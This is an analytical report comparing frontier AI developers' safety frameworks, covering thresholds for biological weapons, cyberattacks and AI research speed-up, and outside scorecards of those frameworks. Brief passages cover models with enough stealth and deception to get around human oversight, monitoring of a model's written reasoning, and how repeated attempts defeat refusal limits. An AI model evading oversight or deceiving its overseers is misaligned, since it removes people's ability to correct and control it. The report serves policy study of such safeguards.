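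Google DeepMind describes people by their resources rather than their training. Help for a trained microbiologist working alone with little money could count towards its threshold, even though she is not a novice in OpenAI's sense. The help must also cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios. The framework does not describe these scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell from the text how much help is enough to meet the threshold.

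The baselines are more similar than their wording suggests. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. These are nearly the same for this purpose, because ChatGPT was only released at the end of 2022. Anthropic states no baseline for its lower threshold. For the upper one, its baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, which included GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could give does not count as uplift.

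Meta rates how much a model contributes to a list of catastrophic outcomes and attaches a release decision to each risk level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a model that provides no significant uplift is a moderate risk, and Meta may release it. A model that provides significant uplift, but does not uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, is a high risk, and Meta does not release it. At the critical level, Meta stops development. Most other developers use the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs before deciding about release.

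### Biological weapons: the upper thresholds

The companies agree much less on thresholds above the level of helping graduates. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to tools and equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" threat without human intervention. The second criterion includes known agents if they are regulated, because OpenAI's concern there is automation rather than novelty.

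A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic says that a small number means something like hundreds, and that the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes.

Suppose a model is an excellent assistant to a leading specialist. It suggests designs she would not have thought of, and with its help she develops a dangerous new agent that she could not have developed alone. The model plausibly crosses OpenAI's threshold, since it has enabled an expert. It does not cross Anthropic's, because it has not replaced the specialist. Now suppose that a different model can run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated agent with nobody present, but is poor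 at designing anything new. It crosses OpenAI's threshold through the second branch, and again it does not cross Anthropic's upper threshold. (It would almost certainly cross the lower one.)

Microsoft's Critical threshold covers both meaningfully helping an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one. Meta's most severe biological outcome is a group with extensive resources meaningfully accelerating the development of an agent with significant new capabilities. Acceleration is a much lower bar than doing the work end to end. Google DeepMind has no upper biological threshold, and the level it added in 2026 covers less serious harm.

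### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 covered significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic added CBRN-4 in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", for example by helping them design novel weapons, speeding up existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers.

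Their successors are the two thresholds in the current policy, which uses only descriptive names for them. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere. CB-1 keeps almost all the wording of CBRN-3 but drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. These changes probably make little difference for most biological cases.

The upper threshold, CB-2, changed more. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the earlier version covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced this with the test of whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. The policy's changelog describes it as a revision "to better track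 the threat model of concern".

The change is substantive, at least compared with CBRN-4. If a model halved the time that good specialists in a state weapons programme needed to develop a new agent, this would count under CBRN-4 as substantially accelerating existing processes. It probably would not count under CB-2, since the programme already had the people whom the model would need to replace. On the other hand, CB-2 isn't limited to states, so a wealthy private group now counts. Anthropic has a good argument for narrowing the kind of help that counts, because a model that saves experts time is much less alarming than one that makes them unnecessary. But it also means that a finding that a model has not crossed CB-2 does not show that it would not have crossed CBRN-4.

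### Cyberattacks

| Developer and threshold | Wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026; dropped a 2025 category) | No cyber threshold in its main policy | None |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (2026; wording unchanged) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Expected harm |
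| Microsoft (2025) | Rates "Offensive Cyberoperations" from low to critical | Capability |
| Amazon (2025) | Uplift beyond other public research or tools | Capability |
| Meta (2025) | Listed outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Capability, tied to outcomes |
| xAI (2025) | Includes cyber weapons under "Malicious Use", a category with quantitative thresholds; no separate cyber threshold identified | Benchmark results |

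OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe the strength of the target, not the person whom the model helps. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" by itself, or by automatically finding and using the kinds of software flaw that matter in real attacks. It reaches Critical if it can exploit zero-days (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in hardened, critical targets without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

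Anterola and colleagues note that neither the High nor the Critical level has a stated baseline. This makes some sense for Critical, since no ordinary hacking tool could do what it describes. It is less satisfactory for High, because criminals already automate parts of their work and it is unclear how much of a bottleneck a model must remove beyond what existing tools have removed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paraphrases the company's Critical threshold in simpler but slightly different terms. It describes a model that can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This omits the requirement that the systems be critical, and arguably covers a model that a person occasionally redirects. OpenAI did not present this public summary as a new definition, but a competitor comparing its own model with Astra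 could reach a different conclusion depending on which version it used.

#### What became of Anthropic's cyber category

Anthropic's own text confirms that it dropped its cyber threshold. The July 2026 edition's table of thresholds has four entries: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The changelog describes later revisions in some detail, and none of them restores the cyber threshold.

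The 2025 text, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, described the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, including the discovery of chains of zero-day exploits. It called the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require "not clear at present", so the policy required nothing specific of a model with this ability.

Anthropic's separate compliance framework, introduced shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, still covers cyber offence, radiological threats and nuclear threats. This might explain why the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) stated in February that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, although Anthropic, a member, removed them from its main policy that month.

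#### One capability, two answers

An invented example shows how the same model can cross OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns capability, but not Google DeepMind's, which concerns expected harm.

Suppose that, without generative AI, criminals make 2,000 serious attempts a year to break into the networks of medium-sized companies. If 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $4 million on average, that makes 100 successes and $400 million of damage a year. A new model can carry out the whole break-in by itself against a reasonably well-defended network. If people could use it without safeguards, attempts would rise to 3,000 and the success rate to 8%. There would be 240 successes and $960 million of damage, so the model would add $560 million of damage a year.

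The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold because it automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, regardless of how many criminals would use it or how much their victims would lose. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on both. Google DeepMind has not defined "severe scale" in money, but if it used the $1 billion figure from the state laws, the model would not cross its threshold because the added damage would be too small.

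If the victims were larger companies that lost $10 million each time, the added damage would be $1.4 billion, and the same model would cross Google DeepMind's threshold. It might also cross the threshold if more people turned to crime, or fall below it if companies improved their defences.

Conversely, a model that writes extremely convincing fraudulent messages could raise the success rate of millions of attacks while people still carried out every other step. The added harm might well be severe, but the model would not automate an operation from end to end. (OpenAI's wording might still include it, since automation is only one way of removing a bottleneck.) So neither company's threshold is stricter in every case.

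Google DeepMind's approach is closer to what matters, since the reason to worry about a hacking model is the damage it could do. But no one can observe that damage before release, so in practice Google DeepMind also looks for the minimum capabilities that would lead to severe harm and tests for them with what it calls early warning evaluations. The two companies' tests may therefore resemble each other more than their definitions do. Outsiders would still need Google DeepMind's estimates of harm to reproduce how it judges from test results whether a model has reached its threshold.

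### AI research and the rate of progress

AI research thresholds cover help that a model gives to the company developing it, not to an attacker. The concern is that AI development could become too fast for anyone to manage its dangers. In METR's comparison, Meta and xAI did not have this threshold.

| Developer and threshold | Condition | Multiple of past rate | Past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026; replaced AI R&D-4 and a higher level) | "double the rate of progress", or a full substitute for its researchers | 2 | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much AI help |
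| OpenAI, High (2025) | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer | None | Researchers' own situation in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, or a superhuman research agent | 5 | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 (2026) | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated | Not dated |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (2026) | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | None | None |
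| Microsoft (2025) | "Advanced Autonomy", including AI research | None | None |
| Amazon (2025) | "Automated AI R&D" | None | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI both specify how much AI progress must speed up to reach their AI research thresholds. If a generation of improvement used to take twelve months, it would take six at Anthropic's threshold and about ten weeks at OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, so that a single lucky release does not count.

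The gap between twofold and fivefold acceleration is larger than it sounds, because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, which has the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Sustaining five times the normal pace for a whole year would produce an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). That last figure is only illustrative, since nobody expects such an increase and OpenAI requires only several months at that pace.

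The companies' thresholds also differ in the past rate of progress they use for comparison. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 10 points a year for a long time and by 15 points in 2024. OpenAI's Critical threshold would require a pace of 75 points a year. Anthropic's would require at least 30 if the 15-point pace lasted for at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Google DeepMind might measure against the long-run 10 points, but its text does not define "substantially", so it could decide either way on whether 22 points a year was a substantial acceleration. A year of 22 points could therefore meet Google DeepMind's threshold while falling well short of the other two.

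Anthropic has had to explain its AI research threshold repeatedly. The February 2026 edition described compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, so the company clarified in April that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. The difference matters because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. If researchers can write twice as many experiments but have no more computing power to run them, most of the extra experiments will wait in a queue.

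OpenAI's High threshold concerns researchers' productivity rather than overall progress. It is met when researchers have gained the equivalent of a good engineer, which could happen while overall progress hardly changed. Most developers will probably reach it before the other thresholds, though many comparisons put it in the same column as Google DeepMind's acceleration level.

Anthropic's July revision addresses the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. The threshold does not apply in this case, because it is meant to detect the beginning of a runaway acceleration, and a steady or falling overall rate gives less reason to expect one. AI could therefore be doing a very large share of the company's research without triggering that part of the threshold. If the shortage then ended, progress could jump quickly,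 and the company would have less warning than it might like.

The other way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's automation level requires AI to be able to do the work of any team of researchers working on AI capabilities at Google, at roughly comparable cost. If AI systems could do everything a team does, but for $40 million a year instead of $10 million, they would meet Anthropic's cost limit but not Google DeepMind's. This difference would soon disappear if the price of computing fell quickly.

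The two companies' thresholds also differ in whether the effect must already have happened. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development, while Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects. A forecast can give earlier warning than an observation, but it is also easier to dispute.

Google DeepMind may use information about its own research progress as evidence. It reasons that outside attackers might try harder than its testers to get dangerous biological help from a model, but that nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. This is a sensible reason to use internal data, but the best evidence about the AI research threshold is therefore confidential business information, whereas an outside laboratory could at least attempt to repeat a biology trial.

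### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

The April 2026 edition added tracked capability levels, which concern harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind's older thresholds, the critical capability levels, concern severe harm. One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to get around basic human oversight. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level yet.

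The biological tracked level helps cover models that a single high threshold misses. Under the older text, a model that made small attacks more likely, but not catastrophic ones, crossed no threshold. Google DeepMind now assesses such a model's remaining risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. For a critical level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The lighter process for the tracked level seems proportionate, but which process applies depends on the border between "significant" and "severe", which has no figures attached.

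Tracked levels differ from alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind already used. An alert threshold is set below the critical level for the same severe harm, so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. A model can reach a tracked level without being near a critical one.

The second tracked level replaced an exploratory category for misalignment. It applies when, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then carries out periodic assessments that include risky uses inside Google, such as building security systems or automating AI research. It may also add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

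Anthropic's threshold for a similar danger also depends on how people use the system. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without improving the model. Under Google DeepMind's threshold, extra access might raise the assessed risk but would not by itself bring the model to the tracked level.

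### xAI's benchmarks

Most developers describe a dangerous ability in prose and then look for tests that would reveal it. xAI put more weight on the test results. Its 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, set out "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. One condition for deployment was that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries.

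Anyone with the same questions can check a number like this, and the company cannot reinterpret it when a result is inconvenient. Neither is true of words such as "meaningful". However, the phrase "may utilize" leaves xAI free not to apply the number.

Another problem is that the share of restricted queries a model answers shows how well its refusals work, but not how much its answers would help. If an old model gives vague textbook answers to 4% of restricted queries and a new model gives expert instructions in response to 4%, both pass, although the new model is far more dangerous.

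Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries fifty versions of a question has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Even so, a limit of one in twenty protects much less against an attacker who keeps trying than against a casual one.

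The figure in xAI's refusal condition is best understood as a test of safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic would first ask whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and then whether their safeguards prevented it. xAI's condition covers only the second question, so it cannot be used to determine when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

### The security levels attached to the thresholds

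Some thresholds come with a recommended standard for protecting a model's weights, and again similar wording leads to different results. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's security levels, in which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

For its biological and cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that the people who would gain most from a biological model are unlikely to be able to steal one from a well-defended company. For cyber, it accepts that states might want the model but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if it leaked. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once models can substitute for leading weapons specialists. That threshold is higher than Google DeepMind's biological one, which justifies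 part of the difference between the recommended levels.

The companies come closest to agreeing on AI research. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for a substantial acceleration and level 4 for full automation, and Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for its single threshold. Both present level 4 as a standard for the whole field and neither promises to reach it alone, so either could decline to meet it because others had not. Google DeepMind may also lower its recommendations if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

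### Applying the words

Terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while assessment methods are still developing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

The texts also leave much of the testing unspecified. Anthropic used to specify some of its evaluations in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and it now says it cannot give highly specific detail about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first external release, but repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it believes the version's new capabilities could undermine the case for safety. It may skip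 the assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a small group of trusted testers.

Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. This could be a reasonable correction to a test that was too easy or a way to postpone an expensive decision, and the framework's wording does not distinguish between the two. Telling them apart would require knowing the model's score, what the company concluded from it, and whether a rival with a similar result concluded the same.

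## What outside reviews of the frameworks have counted and scored

Researchers outside the companies have compared the framework texts in two main ways. METR counts which elements each framework contains, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores how specific and binding the contents are. Six of the twelve companies have identical results in METR's count, but the best of those six scored almost twice as high as the weakest in the other review.

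### Counting elements

METR looks for nine elements in each framework, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. It drew up the list in August 2024 from what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so all three had every element from the start. In March 2025, METR checked nine more frameworks for the same elements, and in December it repeated the count for all twelve companies.

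| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
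| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Agreement fell as the number of frameworks grew, then rose slightly during 2025. In August 2024 every company had every element. By March 2025 all twelve companies had only one element in common, and by December they had three. Across the whole table, the companies had 84 of a possible 108 elements in March (78%) and 89 in December (82%). The increase was mostly because xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere caught up a little.

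Even that small rise is uncertain, because the totals alone do not show whether a company changed its text or METR read the same text differently. xAI did replace a draft with a final version between the two counts. METR also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular uses of AI and do not focus solely on catastrophe, so their frameworks may lack some elements because they have a different purpose.

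METR took its list from the first three frameworks, so the count measures how far later companies followed them and leaves out good ideas that first appeared in later frameworks. For example, NVIDIA has five of the nine elements, but it commits to regular safety drills, and the reviewers who scored the frameworks gave it the highest mark of any company for its incident procedures.

### Scoring the commitments

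The scoring review uses 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the practice, and 50% means a moderate amount of detail with important gaps. A company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that says it will take that step.

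Amazon scored 74% for protecting model weights, the highest of any company reviewed. The reviewers gave it 90% for defining its measures precisely, because it spends nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards. They gave it 50% for evidence that the measures are sufficient, because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified) to verify some of them. The first item counts for 60% of the security score and the second for 40% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74).

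Amazon received 90% for precise security measures, but only 25% for its safeguards against misuse and 10% for its measures against loss of control. Weighted together with security, these give 38% for its safeguards as a whole. It received 8% for monitoring whether risks and safeguards change over time. The two scores count equally, so Amazon's score for treating risk is 23%. Averaging that with the other three groups' scores gives Amazon 18% overall, which is the median. The 90% contributes about 2.4 of those 18 points.

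The table sets these scores beside METR's December count.

| Developer | METR elements, of 9 | Overall score | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
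| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The two reviews' results agree fairly well on which companies are ahead. The six companies with all nine elements also have the six highest scores, with Amazon and Microsoft tied. But while these six are equal in METR's count, their scores differ, most of all in governance, where they range from 12% to 49%.

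A company that copied every best practice would score 54% overall. It would score 75% for governance, where the median is 20%, and 39% for risk analysis, where the median is 17%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but their risk analysis much less, because even the best current practice there is weak.

It is less clear that one company could combine all these practices. Companies outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) have the best scores on 16 of the 65 criteria. The reviewers suggest that some of these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

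### Why the counts and the scores differ

METR gives credit if a framework contains an element at all, while the scoring reviewers assess how much the company has committed to. For example, the two reviews agree on which companies address capability elicitation. METR found it in seven frameworks, and the other five companies all scored zero on the matching criterion. But the seven companies' scores range from 25% for Amazon to 90% for OpenAI.

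The gap is larger for accountability. METR counts all twelve companies because they all intend to have some form of oversight. But only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and only G42 had a formal management risk committee. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The reviews sometimes use similar names for different things. METR credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with rules on the timing and frequency of evaluations, but the reviewers who scored the frameworks gave all three zero for evaluation frequency. METR's category includes rules about the stage at which testing happens, such as before deployment. The scoring reviewers wanted companies to repeat tests at fixed intervals and whenever training had scaled up by a set amount.

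The two reviews disagree on halting. METR found that Google DeepMind had conditions for halting both deployment and development, but the scoring reviewers gave the company 10% for its policy on stopping when safeguards are inadequate. They gave xAI 50%, although METR found that it had conditions only for halting deployment. xAI's score looks generous, since the reviewers themselves describe its commitment as heavily hedged. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

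A company can also weaken its commitments while its count of elements stays the same or rises. Between METR's two editions, xAI gained two elements and lost one, but the scoring reviewers found that its framework became weaker in several places over the same period. xAI promised outside testing of safeguards in its February 2025 draft but not in the final August version, and it changed "would" to "may" in many passages. It also dropped specific capability thresholds from the final version, yet METR credited it with capability thresholds in both editions.

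Google DeepMind's revision bears more directly on convergence. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, which is close to the threshold Anthropic uses now. Version 3.0 replaced this with unspecified "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed their quantitative benchmarks. None of these changes could affect METR's count, because Google DeepMind had capability thresholds before and after. Google DeepMind also diverged from OpenAI by adding manipulation to its framework in the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion.

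The companies leave out many of the same things, and on this point the scores show more agreement than the counts do. None has a serious process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. Nine scored zero on this and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework included a useful workstream dedicated to identifying new categories of risk, and OpenAI became more like its peers in this respect by removing it.

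### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades each company as a whole. Safety frameworks are one of its six domains and account for 4 of its 37 indicators. The other domains include current harms, governance and information sharing. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public data and information the companies provided.

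Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. On the usual US scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a C is worth 2.0, so OpenAI seems to have missed a C+ by 0.02, while Google DeepMind earned its C by 0.01.

The Index's grades for frameworks alone run from B− to F. If it lists companies in order of overall rank, the top four received B− (Anthropic), C+ (OpenAI), C (Google DeepMind) and C− (Meta). The scoring review has the same top two but puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Another public scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

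The scoring reviewers attribute such differences to their narrower scope. They read only the framework texts, in which Meta is more explicit about how harm could come about and Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion, whereas other assessors also give credit for safety research and reports on individual models. The difference in scope probably explains most of the difference in overall rankings. It accounts less well for the Index's separate grade for frameworks, where Google DeepMind is apparently still ahead. The Index's panel may have weighed the texts differently, and it graded them later, after Google DeepMind had revised its framework.

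Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Seven months earlier, METR had counted conditions for halting both deployment and development at all four. The reviewers' finding is the panel's most important for convergence because, if the panel is right, the leading companies have in one sense been converging on weaker promises.

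Mistral, which came last in the Index, told AFP that the assessment did not suit its approach of releasing open-weight models. The objection has some merit, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers, and so will do badly on any indicator that rewards such controls. But a company that releases open weights can still publish thresholds and test its models before release, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

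Some grades may also be lower because companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer it, and three of the four failed overall. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a low grade reflects poor practices and how much reflects missing information. Participation has also changed over time. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition. Comparisons between editions therefore partly reflect what companies chose to disclose.

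### How much weight the scores can bear

Small differences in the scoring review mean very little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If OpenAI adopted the testing schedule for which Anthropic received 100%, it would gain about 1.25 points and probably take first place. The larger gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is much harder to attribute to a few debatable judgements.

The totals also give little weight to some of the commitments that matter most. Both METR's December edition and the scoring review used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's score on the criterion for halting was 50%, and that criterion makes up 3.25% of the total. If the reviewers cut the score to zero because of the February 2026 rewrite and changed nothing else, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points. Critics saw this change as the end of the policy's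 central promise, and it would barely show in the overall result. (The new Risk Reports might well win back some of the lost points.)

The reviewers reward clear statements even when the content is lenient. Meta scored 75% for describing unacceptable outcomes because it lists them for each danger. xAI scored 50%, partly because it specifies more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to severe harm without defining it. These scores help readers judge whether outsiders could hold a company to its word, but they do not show which company would tolerate the least harm. The reviewers acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model.

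There are some reasons for caution about SaferAI's review. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The reviewers disclose this, and G42 is also among the leaders in METR's separate count, but a company advised by the people who designed the criteria has an obvious advantage. The review is also inconsistent in places. In the summary, the reviewers praise Google DeepMind for naming three councils that take part in risk decisions, but in the record of changes they note that version 3.0 removed the councils' names.

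The reviewers published more than 100,000 words explaining their scores, including the passages they relied on, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can identify the exact judgement it disputes. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Both METR and the scoring reviewers assess only what companies have written. A company will therefore score too low if its framework is vague but its internal procedures are strict, and too high if it makes detailed promises and ignores them. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card.

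## What the developers have agreed in industry bodies

METR and SaferAI compared documents that each company had written alone. Some of these companies also publish joint papers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, that state which parts of their thresholds they consider shared. Three of them now want to create a separate body to set safety standards for the most advanced models.

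### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. According to its *Membership* page, a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. These six companies were still the only members in June 2025, so the other six companies in METR's comparison (xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic) did not belong.

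The Frontier Model Forum draws on its members' staff and outside experts, and publishes each paper after what its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page calls "careful review". The papers are not binding, so a member can depart from one without breaking a commitment. They rarely attribute a view to a particular company, so outsiders cannot tell which companies wanted a given sentence and which only accepted it.

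In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and "capabilities of concern", their only agreement that involves action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* page gives weapons development, offensive hacking and model autonomy as examples of these capabilities. Sharing this information could help Anthropic, whose promises to delay depend, as described earlier, on knowing what its competitors' models can do. But outsiders see little of what the members exchange beyond occasional progress updates, the latest from February 2026.

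### Kinds of threshold and kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes four ways to set a threshold: by the computing power used in training, by the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, by what the model can do, or by whether the model would enable a listed catastrophic outcome. The Forum reports that most frameworks use capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk and indicate danger better than computing power does. It considers computing power useful at best as a first filter, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous.

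The brief also gives the industry's reasons for not stating a numerical limit on risk, an omission SaferAI criticised in all twelve frameworks. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have accident records and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have neither. This reasonably explains why a company cannot calculate its risk precisely, but it is a weaker reason for not saying how much risk the company would accept, since choosing a limit does not require accident data.

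The Frontier Model Forum's brief leaves open how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and how to use different kinds of threshold together. In April, the Forum took up the first question in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes three kinds of assessment that developers commonly use.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. If the comparison doesn't show that the model is safe, the developer can look for bottlenecks, which are skills that an attack depends on. For example, if experts think novices fail mainly at laboratory work, testers check whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part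 of the attack from beginning to end, using harmless substitutes, and measure how much more often people succeed with the model than without it.

The Forum presents this order as a conceptual guide and leaves each company to choose its methods. Two companies could therefore treat equally capable models differently. Suppose each has a new model that scores 68% on the same biology test. One company has already released a model that scored 70%, so its new model passes on the relative assessment alone. The other has released nothing that scored above 55%, so it must run the slower tests. If the first company misjudged its earlier model, the error carries over to every later model that scores no higher.

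The Forum names some commonly used tests, including LAB-Bench and a set of questions about knowledge that might help with weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't recommend a pass mark for any of them, and it accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". That position is reasonable in a young field, but it allows developers to continue almost any current practice.

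### The agreed threshold for biology

The strongest claim of convergence is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025). The Forum found that all six members used "slight variations on the same core" threshold, and it called this an emerging consensus. A model meets this threshold, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift", if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

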